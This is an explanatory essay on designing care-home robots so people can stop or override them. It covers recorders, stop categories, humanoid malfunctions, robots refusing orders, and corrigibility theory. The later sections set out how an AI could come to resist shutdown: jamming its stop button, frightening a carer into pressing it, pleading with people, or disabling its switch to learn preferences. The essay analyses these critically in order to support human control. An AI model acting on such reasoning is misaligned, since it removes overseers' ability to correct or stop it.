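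After the collision with the walking frame, the recorder would show that the software measured 2.0 metres of clear floor and that the robot hit something 1.6 seconds later, after travelling only 0.8 metres. These records would lead a technician to check the distance sensor rather than the brakes, even if someone had already wiped the sensor clean.

However, the draft standard makes almost every field in the records of the robot's operation optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. This is understandable because robots have different sensors, but a manufacturer could comply with the draft and still store little more than the time.

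Storage is also limited, so new records overwrite the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds. With only 30 seconds, the tray robot would erase its record of the collision before anyone had helped the resident up. Even with 25 hours, a robot that went back to work after a resident's fall on Friday would have no record of it by Monday. The recorder should therefore save a protected copy whenever the bumper is hit or someone presses the stop button.

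Winfield and colleagues want investigators to use the recorder for near misses as well as accidents. Near misses are useful because they happen more often. If the tray robot has one collision every four months and 20 near misses for each collision, the home gets about five chances a month to discover the problem before anybody is hurt.

The robot can automatically log only the near misses it detects, such as those that make it brake hard. If the greasy sensor misses a resident who steps aside just in time, the recorder will show an uneventful trip, and only a person can report what happened. Carers are less likely to report a near miss if they expect blame. For this reason, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. A rise in reports is hard to interpret, because it may mean the robot has got worse or staff have become more willing to report.

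### Does a recorder belong in someone's bedroom?

A recorder in a care home may capture a resident in her bedroom when she is half-dressed, in pain or talking to her family, and she may have no practical way to avoid it. The home's management could also use the records to check how quickly the carers work. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the ethical black box but acknowledged that researchers still had to work out what it should record, how often and over what period, and how to keep the data private.

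Most investigations don't need pictures or sound. The draft by Winfield and colleagues makes camera images and microphone recordings optional. Distances, speeds and bumper contacts were enough to explain the collision with the walking frame. Overwriting old records also helps protect privacy, because data from an ordinary day soon disappears.

This reply answers much but not all of the objection. Even without a camera, a list of times and places can show when a resident was in her room and whether she left her lunch. Some accidents are also hard to explain without a picture, such as when a learned controller mistakes a resident for a curtain. A reasonable compromise would be to record only numbers in bedrooms, allow short, protected video clips in corridors when the bumper is hit, and prevent management from opening any of these records unless an incident has been reported. A resident who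 still objects should be able to have a carer bring her lunch.

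## What must a robot have for a person to stop it or take over?

To intervene when she sees a collision coming, a carer needs more than the stop button on the tray robot's casing. She also has to know what the robot is doing, her command has to reach it, and the robot has to be able to get to a safe state from wherever it is.

### Seeing the robot's state and changing it

According to ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a system can be controlled if it meets two conditions. It must show the controller (a person or another external agent) its state well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept the controller's instructions and carry them out, so that its state changes.

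The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the tray robot has a green light that means "driving normally". If the greasy sensor measures 2.0 metres of clear floor when the walking frame is only 0.8 metres away, the light stays green because the software has detected nothing wrong. If a screen showed the measured distance instead, a carer who could see the frame could at least compare the reading with the actual distance.

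A learned controller computes motor commands from a long list of numbers that changes many times a second, which no carer could follow. ISO/IEC recommends that designers define states that are meaningful for the job, last long enough to test, and are visible to qualified people. Designers should also define a way to put the system into each state. For the tray robot, the states might be "waiting", "driving", "lowering a tray" and "stopped".

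A control point is a part of the system where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a radio receiver. Not everyone needs access to all of them. A carer could use the stop button and the steering, while only a technician could change the speed limit. ISO/IEC also defines an "out of control state", in which the system cannot receive or execute workable instructions, for instance because communication failed. A stop button wired directly to the brakes would still work if the radio link failed, so the robot should have one even if every carer has a tablet to control it.

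### One transfer of control, second by second

In a control transfer, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. ISO/IEC calls these steps disengagement and engagement. In this example, the robot is driving at 0.5 metres per second towards a wet patch of floor that its sensors don't detect, and a carer takes over with her tablet. As before, the robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake.

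| Time | Distance to the wet patch | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.00 m | The robot is driving and the carer is looking elsewhere |
| 2.0 s | 3.00 m | She notices the wet patch |
| 3.5 s | 2.25 m | She taps "take over" |
| 3.6 s | 2.20 m | The robot starts to brake |
| 3.9 s | 2.13 m | It stands still, and the learned controller releases the wheels |
| 6.0 s | 2.13 m | She has read the display and confirms that she has control |
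| 14.0 s | Past it | She has steered round the patch and taps "hand back" |
| 15.0 s | Past it | The robot has checked its position and drives on |

Nobody is steering between 3.9 and 6.0 seconds, which is harmless because the brakes are on. If the learned controller had released the wheels while the robot was moving, the robot could have rolled about a metre in those 2.1 seconds.

The transfer takes 13 seconds of the carer's attention and delays lunch by a few seconds. ISO/IEC includes time, energy, other resources and side effects in the cost of control. If the carer had to let go of an unsteady resident to use the tablet, the side effect could easily be worse than a robot on a wet floor.

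Each side can also be wrong about who has control. The carer may think she is steering when the tablet has lost its connection, or she may put the tablet down without handing back control. ISO/IEC wants designers to remove or reduce such uncertainty. The tablet could therefore send the tray robot a signal every tenth of a second while the carer has her thumb on the screen, and the robot could brake when the signal stops. After she hands back control, the robot should also stay still until it has determined its position.

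ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which includes functional and non-functional tests, from validation. A functional test of the tray robot might check that "take over" works in every state, including while the arm is lowering a tray. A non-functional test might measure how long the transfer takes. One fast attempt proves little, but if 300 in a row succeed in time, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 would be late. Carers could validate the control by using it during a real lunch, since engineers in a quiet laboratory are probably quicker with the tablet.

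### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for the company's robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the robot brakes under control and loses power once it is standing still. A category 2 stop is the same, except that the power stays on.

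Cutting the power immediately gives up control over how a machine stops. Each joint of a robot arm then brakes as fast as possible, so the arm can leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. Other machines coast to a halt, and Schneider Electric warns people to stay out of the area while they do. If a machine holds a sheet of material under tension, a sudden loss of power might break the sheet, according to Control Design, which still recommends cutting the power immediately (a category 0 stop) in a fire.

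The tray robot has the same problem with soup. If it brakes from 0.5 metres per second in 0.3 seconds, it decelerates at about 1.7 metres per second squared, and the surface of the soup tilts by almost 10 degrees. In a bowl 16 centimetres wide, the soup rises about 1.4 centimetres at the front, and sloshing can raise it further. If the robot brakes over a full second, the soup rises only about 0.4 centimetres, but the braking distance grows from 7.5 to 25 centimetres. It is better for the robot to brake hard when a resident is in its way and gently when she is sitting beside it with the bowl at the height of her lap.

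A Category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered, suits a short pause, such as waiting for a resident to pass. wenglor's *Stop Category* says that designers must not use it to shut down a machine in a dangerous situation. With its motors still powered, a robot could start moving again if its software made another mistake.

The categories describe how a robot stops, while the terms "emergency stop" and "protective stop" describe why. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while a safeguard such as a sensor that detects people can trigger a protective stop automatically. In ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, part of a safety manual for ABB robots, either type can be a category 0 or a category 1 stop. The manual treats the emergency stop as an additional measure that must not replace safeguards. This makes sense because a button protects people only if somebody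 presses it in time.

Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. If the tray robot's bumper and red button shared one relay, a single stuck contact could disable both.

### Why can't a legged robot just switch off?

The tray robot stays upright without power because it stands on wheels. A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it can fall over when the power goes off.

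With stiff legs, it would fall roughly like a pencil balanced on its tip. If its centre of mass is at height $h$ and it starts with a small lean $\theta_0$, its lean after $t$ seconds is about

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, a lean of 1 degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. A bystander has little time to get away, and an elderly resident has practically none.

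The fall can also do far more damage than a collision at walking pace. An 80-kilogram robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has 10 joules of kinetic energy, while a fall that lowers its centre of mass by 0.8 metres releases about 630 joules. In Mint's 2026 report *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers told the reporter that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but few humanoids have yet worked close to people.

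According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the American company's humanoid robot, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller but put it outside the robot, which created a new danger because Digit fell when communication failed. Agility later moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop. Every Digit the company has deployed still works behind physical barriers.

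A category 1 stop works only if the parts that balance the robot still work. If a knee motor or the balancing software has failed, the robot may fall when it stops. Neura Robotics, a German company, told Mint that its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself "like an imploding building". This should keep it from falling on somebody a metre away, but it would not protect a person underneath its arms.

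In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which avoids people, stops, or sits down when they come close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Sitting is a sensible safe state because the robot has less far to fall. But the evidence so far comes from the manufacturer. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that Agility does not expect general availability until the end of 2027. A robot also needs time, power and clear floor space to sit down.

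Other companies avoid the problem by using wheels. Dexmate, a Californian firm, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder told Mint that the robot "will not fall". In a care home with level floors and lifts, legs seem to add too little to justify the risk.

### What the new standards require

ISO's draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. TecnoAndroid reported that the draft was still with the committee in September 2026 and that ISO's members had not yet voted on it. Mint reports that publication is expected in mid-2028.

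Even then, the standard won't apply to care homes, because ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO refers readers to ISO 13482 for other settings. The first part also covers only the robot itself, so a later part will have to cover how a company installs and uses it.

In late February 2026, China published a broader framework, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's standard system for humanoid robots. One of its six parts covers safety and ethics. According to Robotics & Automation News, the framework calls for emergency stops and limits on force. It also requires a "minimum risk condition", meaning that a robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation must default to a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms.

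This rule is good for a wheeled robot, unless the robot is holding something like a pot of tea over a bed. It needs more detail for a legged robot, which may fall if it freezes mid-step. Lowering the arms also requires power and working joints. The framework includes guidelines on when a person has to intervene, but a manufacturer would still need to know how quickly the robot must reach its safe state and which failures it must withstand while doing so.

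A separate Chinese standard from May 2025 grades humanoids from L1 to L5 by how independently they work. At L4 a human backup is available, and at L5 the robot needs no human. Robotics & Automation News proposes a second scale for how much harm a robot could do, since a light, slow L5 robot is much less dangerous than a heavy, fast one. An L5 robot may also need somebody to stop it, even though it needs no help with its job.

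### What happened when humanoids malfunctioned?

A factory video that spread in May 2025 shows an H1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, hanging from a crane and suddenly flailing its arms near two workers. Reports disagree on how it stopped. Heise's *Malfunction* says the test engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone. Boing Boing (2025) says a worker pulled the crane back and the robot stopped moving once it was hanging in the air. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, says one of the men regained control by adjusting the support structure.

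The cause is also uncertain. Fox News' *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* cites engineers and robotics experts who blamed the tether. They said the balancing software did not allow for it, so the robot registered the pull as a constant fall and kept trying to correct it. TechSpot, however, called the cause unclear and noted that the video was undated.

A second H1 malfunctioned later in 2025 while its owner, Cix Liv, and his colleagues were working on remotely piloted fighting robots. Liv blamed human error, explaining in VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that the team "ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A policy here is a learned controller, and one that relies on resistance from the floor may make larger and larger movements without it. Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during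 lab testing session* describes what appears to be the same test, in which the thrashing robot damaged equipment and brought down a crane.

Liv's explanation makes the tether theory of the factory incident more plausible. It also casts doubt on lifting a robot as a way to stop it. The first H1 reportedly stopped when it hung in the air, but the second thrashed because its feet were off the ground.

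In August 2026, a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing reportedly lost its remote connection, fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs on the exhibition floor. Engineers tried to restrain it but seemed unable to power it down immediately, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* also attributes the behaviour to a communication failure. Both accounts draw on social media videos, so the cause is unconfirmed.

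If they are right, the robot was in ISO/IEC's "out of control" state, and it did the opposite of what China's framework calls for when a robot loses its connection. The loss of a remote signal is easy to foresee. The robot was already on the floor, so cutting its power was unlikely to make it fall further, and a power cutoff button on its body would probably have been enough.

Holding a robot down is a poor substitute for such a button. The H1's joints can produce up to 365 pound-feet of torque, according to Fox News. At the end of a limb half a metre long, that produces a force of about 990 newtons, roughly the weight of 100 kilograms.

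### Changing course without stopping

Often a carer wants the delivery to go ahead and may only want the robot to wait or slow down. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses the word "intervenability" for systems that let people do this. People can review what such a system is doing and temporarily change its course without running it continuously, and afterwards it returns to normal.

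Herrmann uses the automatic brakes in lorries to show how a temporary override differs from an ordinary off-switch. When a car joins the motorway just ahead, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the system for a short, preset time would let drivers avoid the unnecessary braking without leaving them unprotected for the rest of the journey.

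The interventions fall into six levels, which require increasing mental effort. The examples for the tray robot are invented.

| Level | What the person does | Example for the tray robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process for a while | Makes it wait until a group has passed |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control | Steers it round a wet patch |
| 3 | Changes a threshold or rule for now | Limits it to half speed on this trip |
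| 4 | Changes something to see what happens | Tries a wider gap from doorways for one round |
| 5 | Changes how it will act for a future period | Keeps it out of one corridor on Friday afternoon |
| 6 | Changes linked processes, allowing for side effects | Delays lunch and the collection of dirty trays |

Herrmann lists several design requirements. People need enough information to decide whether to intervene and what effect that might have, and they should not have to remember the system's previous settings. The controls must be as quick to reach as an emergency stop. People must be able to end an intervention quickly and undo its effects if necessary. They should also be able to choose whether to change what the system senses, decides or does.

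Everyone affected, not just the person who intervened, must be able to tell when an intervention begins and ends. If one carer has paused the robot, a colleague who didn't see this needs to know that it isn't broken and may start again. The system should also keep a record of interventions and the reasons for them. If carers pause the robot outside the dining room every day at noon, somebody should permanently change its route or timetable.

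A robot that shares a corridor with people can be dangerous if it returns to normal operation automatically. If a carer pauses the tray robot for 30 seconds but is still in front of it after 35, a timer meant for carers who forget to restart it could already have set it moving. The robot should check that its path is clear before it moves, and after an emergency stop it should wait for a person to restart it. With those precautions, level 1 would be useful in a care home, because carers who can pause the robot easily are less likely to put up with bad behaviour to avoid an awkward restart.

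There is still little evidence for intervenability. Herrmann derived the six levels from a theory of how people plan their actions rather than from experiments, and no empirical study had yet established the design requirements. Isolated examples exist, such as the party button on a heating system, but nobody has built a complete interface of this kind. Even with a well-designed interface, busy carers might not notice that they need to intervene.

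### Is an override that comes too late worthless?

It is tempting to say that an override is worthless if it can't bring the robot to a safe state in the time available. For a particular accident, the test is whether

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{stop}} \le t_{\text{available}}$$

The carer stopped the tray robot before the wet patch with several seconds to spare. The robot travels 12.5 centimetres after it receives a stop command, so the command had to arrive by the 7.75-second mark. Because she took 1.5 seconds to tap the screen, she could have noticed the patch as late as the 6.25-second mark.

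With the walking frame 0.8 metres away, the command would have to arrive within 1.35 seconds. It would arrive too late even if she noticed the danger instantly. The tablet can't prevent that collision, so the manufacturer can't count it as a safeguard.

But a late stop can still reduce the harm. Suppose the command arrives when the robot is 10 centimetres from a resident. It travels 5 centimetres before the brakes act and brakes over the last 5, so it hits her at about 0.29 metres per second instead of 0.5, with a third of the energy. That might still knock over a frail resident, but a sturdier one might keep her balance.

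On a legged robot, a late or badly designed override can be worse than none. If somebody cuts the power while the robot is leaning over a resident's bed, it may fall on the resident, whereas it might have finished the job safely if left alone. Stopping a wheeled robot that can brake is less dangerous than stopping a robot that can only stop quickly by falling.

The right safe state also depends on what the robot is doing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that industrial automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's authorisation triggers the correct response. The tray robot might brake immediately in a corridor, but before stopping elsewhere it might need to back out of a bedroom doorway or put down a teapot at a bedside. These responses take different lengths of time, so the manufacturer has to test each one separately.

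Designers can also give people more time to react. If the tray robot sounded a tone and waited three seconds before lowering each tray, a resident would have time to move her hand or tell it to stop. At 30 deliveries a day, this would add 90 seconds to the robot's work each day.

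## When may a robot refuse an order, and must it always accept being stopped?

A person who can stop a robot can also give it bad orders. If a carer sends the tray robot down the corridor without noticing that a resident has fallen there, the robot should stay where it is.

An order to act tells a robot to begin or continue something, while an order to stop withdraws permission for what it is doing. A robot that refuses to act can still be controllable. If it refuses to deliver lunch, for example, it stands still, and the carer can deliver the meal herself or ask someone to change the robot's instructions, but she may have no remedy left if it refuses to stop.

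### Robots that say no

The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no* describes a car ordered to reverse while a dog is asleep behind it, and a kitchen robot ordered to lift a knife and walk forward while it is behind a chef. Both orders are harmless in most situations, so the manufacturer can't remove them from the available commands. The robot has to check its surroundings and either avoid the harm or refuse.

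In healthcare, staff may even have a duty to use robots that can refuse. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) propose a "Partnership Principle", under which a person may use an autonomous robot for a task only if she reasonably believes that the robot will not violate her own moral, ethical or legal obligations. A nurse must not give a resident a harmful drug, even if a manager tells her to, so under this principle she should not leave his medication to a robot that hands over any drug on anyone's order.

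*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a program that checks five conditions before a robot accepts an order. The examples for the tray robot are invented.

| Condition | What the program checks | When the tray robot might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does it have a procedure for the task? | A carer asks it to make a bed |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to do the task? | The tray is too heavy for its arm |
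| Priority and timing | Can it do the task now? | It is already carrying someone's lunch |
| Social role | Does the speaker's role oblige it to obey? | A visitor sends it to the shop |
| Permissibility | Would the task violate a norm? | A resident is lying in its path |

In their program, a supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain others. The robot rejects an order from either if carrying it out might harm anyone, including the robot itself.

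In one demonstration, a small humanoid robot stood near the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because its sonar detected no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. Then the person promised to catch it, and the robot walked off the table.

The program could not check that promise. In their Scientific American article *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked the robot into a damaging fall. If a carer could overrule the tray robot's safety check by saying "I'll hold her", the resident's safety would depend on the carer keeping her word. So the manufacturer should decide in advance which refusals users can overrule. A carer might reasonably overrule a refusal to enter a bedroom after 9 p.m., but nobody should be able to overrule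 a refusal to drive at a person.

A refusal can also leave someone without help. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) counts it as a mistake if a care-home robot leaves the common area, where it is supposed to be available, because a resident asks for help in her room. That may be right about the robot's duties, but the resident could be ill, so the robot should call a carer before it refuses.

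People often give way when a robot objects. In an experiment that Briggs and Scheutz describe in Scientific American, adults had to order a robot to knock down three towers of cans. The robot told them that it had built the red tower itself and was very proud of it. It obeyed every order from one group, and everyone in that group had it knock down the red tower. With the other group, it protested three times before it would obey, and the third time it knelt and made a sobbing noise. In that group, 12 of 23 people left the red tower standing.

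This is encouraging if the robot has a good reason to refuse, but these people gave way to a machine's supposed pride. A manufacturer could use the same trick to discourage customers from switching a robot off. The tray robot may explain why it won't drive on, but it should never plead when somebody stops it.

### Why refusing to stop is different

The error that makes a stop necessary may also make the robot's software classify the stop as unnecessary. If the tray robot could reject stop orders that it calculated to be pointless, then when a greasy sensor missed an obstacle, the robot would reject the order that could prevent a collision. If it refuses an order to act because it detects an obstacle that isn't there, usually the only result is that lunch arrives late.

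The five conditions therefore should not apply to orders to stop. A robot must stop even if it is busy or its task is important.

Medical ethics supports this difference. Hutler and colleagues explain that the principle of "do no harm" gives more weight to not causing harm than to preventing it. By that principle, the harm a robot might cause by carrying on against an order counts for more than the harm it might fail to prevent by halting.

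Robots may also press people too hard, as well as obey too readily. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, describes a rehabilitation robot that pushes a patient beyond her comfort level and a care robot that insists on an action. According to the guide, participants in studies of healthcare robots rejected physical restraint outright but accepted repeated reminders to take medication. Some older adults wanted to keep the right to decline exercise suggested by a robot.

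Suppose a rehabilitation robot is moving a patient's arm through ten repetitions and she says "stop" after the seventh. The robot can tell her that finishing all ten might well be better for her recovery, but if it keeps moving her arm, it is using force on her.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, defends machines that sometimes override their users. The main example is a guide dog, which refuses to step forward when a car is coming. Mirsky's model for a robot has five steps. The robot needs standing goals, such as keeping its user safe. It interprets the user's immediate command, infers how she plans to carry it out, and checks that plan for conflicts with its goals. If it finds one, it can suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override her.

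The guide dog only refuses to act, which fits well with controllability. But at the higher levels of Mirsky's scale of disobedience, a machine may take control from its user for a limited time, or break its own limits, as when a warehouse robot leaves its fenced area to remove explosives from a fire. As a safeguard, Mirsky wants human designers to keep "ultimate control", for example over a surgical robot's thresholds for acting on its own. This is sensible, but it would not help a patient who wants the robot to stop immediately, because the designers are not present.

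An order can be a stop even if it is worded as an order to act. If the tray robot has parked on a resident's foot, "move back" should count as a stop because it is an order to end what the robot is doing to her, and refusing it would prolong the harm.

### A patient in its arms, a motorway and a stranger

Suppose a robot is lifting a resident from her bed to a wheelchair and she calls out "stop". The robot should end the transfer by lowering her onto the bed or chair, whichever is closer, without letting its arms go limp or freeze. It has accepted her order, although it takes a few more seconds to come to rest. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on goals that allow correction, cites a 2023 proposal by Carey and Everitt that shutting a system down should not cause harm.

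A robot that is allowed to delay stopping could easily delay indefinitely, so designers should fix the lowering movement and its maximum duration in advance rather than let a learned controller determine when to stop.

A similar problem arises when a passenger orders a driverless car to stop on a motorway. At 30 metres per second, moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop the car in 10 seconds and 150 metres, but would leave it in a lane with lorries behind it. If there is a lay-by 600 metres ahead, the car can stop there in 25 seconds. It should accept the order immediately and tell the passenger where it will stop. Otherwise, she can't tell for the first 15 seconds whether the car is ignoring her, because it won't have started to slow down. She also needs a separate command for emergencies such as smoke in the car, when 25 seconds may be too long.

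The third case is a stop order from someone with no authority over the robot. In an example from Scientific American, a care robot takes an elderly woman to a park, and a prankster orders it to buy him a pizza while she dozes. The robot should refuse. But if the same man shouts "stop" because the robot is about to push her wheelchair off a kerb, it should stop even though he has no authority over it.

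Suppose visitors stop the tray robot 1,000 times a year. In 999 cases there is no danger and lunch is a minute late, but one stop prevents a broken hip. If the robot ignored visitors, the home would avoid about 17 hours of delays a year, but someone would break a hip. It is better to let anyone stop the robot and let only staff restart it.

A hospital robot carrying urgently needed blood should stop if a stranger presses its stop button, but it should alert staff immediately so that they can send it on. A machine that performs chest compressions is an exception to letting anyone press the button. Even a short pause could be dangerous, so only the medical team should be able to stop it.

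### The Off-Switch Game

A designer can make sure the tray robot can be stopped by wiring a button to its brakes. This may not be enough for a much more capable robot that can plan ahead and disable its own switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal is easier to achieve while the robot is running, so it can have a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct.

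*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot aims to do what is valuable for the person but is uncertain how valuable a particular action would be. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and let her allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of 0.

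For example, a future care robot might have to decide whether to clear away a resident's tray. With probability 0.9 she has finished, and clearing it is worth +10. With probability 0.1 she is still eating, and it is worth -20. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$$

If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and prevents the bad one, so the expected value is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. Deferring therefore has the higher expected value, which is all that an "incentive" to defer means in this model.

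Now suppose the person judges wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows only a share $1-e$ of the good actions and lets through a share $e$ of the bad ones:

$$0.9(1-e) \times 10 - 0.1e \times 20 = 9 - 11e$$

This is more than 7 only if $e$ is below $2/11$, or about 0.18. The table shows the same calculation for robots that are surer or less sure that the action is good.

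| Probability that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.10 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Never pays |

The incentive to defer gets weaker as the robot becomes surer or the person less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible. For a person who makes mistakes, they assume that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The incentive to defer is then

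$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is how sharply the person's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty therefore strengthens the incentive only if her decisions depend on whether the action is good. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

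Russell, who helped devise the game, later proposed more broadly that designers build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from people's behaviour. But according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that is too uncertain will be ineffective, while an overconfident one will be hard to correct.

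They accept that some people should not have the off switch. They say it would be irresponsible for a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child "a big red off switch". Withholding the switch is reasonable if a parent or a remote operator can stop the car instead.

It is less reasonable in a care home. Suppose the robot's software estimates that a resident with dementia gets 30% of such decisions wrong. Deferring to her is worth $9 - 11 \times 0.3 = 5.7$, so the robot takes her tray without asking. But the lunch is hers, and by the argument from autonomy and dignity she may keep it even if clearing it would be better for her.

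A defender of the game could answer that the value should include her wishes, so taking the tray against her will would be a bad result. That is a good reply, but whether the robot defers then depends largely on how its designers define a wrong decision. The estimate of her error rate can also be wrong. If the software puts a carer's error rate at 25% when it is really 5%, the robot acts, with an expected value of 7, when deferring would have had an expected value of 8.45.

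### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require more of a system than leaving its off switch alone. A goal-directed system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or evading them. By their definition, it must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it creates. They say it is easy to make simple machines shut down when a button is pressed. The problem arises with machines capable enough to disable the button or talk people out of pressing it.

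A robot can be given a score for shutting down when someone presses its stop button, but Soares and colleagues prove that too low a score can favour preventing shutdown and too high a score can favour causing it. Suppose finishing a lunch round is worth 10 points, and there is a 30% chance that a carer will press the button first. The robot could give up 1 point to jam the button and be sure of 9. If shutting down is worth $c$, leaving the button alone is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3c$, so jamming it is better whenever $c$ is below about 6.7. If $c$ is 20, the robot does better by frightening the carer into pressing the button.

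Setting $c$ to 10 removes both incentives in this example. But if being switched off is worth exactly as much as carrying on, the robot gains nothing by repairing a broken button. Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

They also doubted that uncertainty would solve the problem. In their example, a machine's goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers assume they can correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The machine might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out. In their view, it would probably still resist being turned off "so that it stops drugging people". Uncertainty therefore makes a machine correctable only on the questions its designers left open.

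Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it could learn this another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide whether to act.

A robot may also have information that the person lacks. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), work by Garber and colleagues shows that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, a robot may detect smoke that a carer hasn't noticed and calculate that the carer is wrong to switch the robot off. The calculation might be correct, but the carer can't tell whether the smoke sensor is faulty. It would be better for the robot to raise the alarm and then let the carer switch it off.

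These are strong objections to relying on uncertainty alone, but uncertainty may still be necessary in some designs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot facing an imperfectly rational person, and finds that the robot refrains from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain.

### Theoretical replies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent proposals try to make a robot accept correction without relying on uncertainty about what people want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks the robot's goals in strict order. If keeping the off switch working ranks above delivering lunch, no number of lunches can justify disabling the switch. The proof is for a version of the off-switch game in which the person and the robot may have different information. An engineer would still have to define "a working switch" for a real robot, including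 whether a functioning switch counts if a trolley blocks the way to it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* addresses a different weakness of the off-switch game, which assumes that the robot already aims at what is valuable for the person. Nobody knows how to ensure this. The transformation is meant to turn any goal into one that allows shutdown without giving the robot a reason to prevent or cause it. That would be a considerable advantage, but a robot with a bad goal would still do harm until somebody noticed. The original goal would also have to ensure that shutdown is safe, for example when the lifting robot is holding the resident.

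*The Veto Variable* (2026) explains the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to give robots incomplete preferences. Such a robot might prefer delivering ten lunches to delivering eight in a shift of the same length, but have no preference between a shorter and a longer shift. It would then have no reason to give anything up to stay switched on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines such ideas with Russell's uncertainty. Its model also requires the robot's preferences about its task and about shutdown to be independent of each other.

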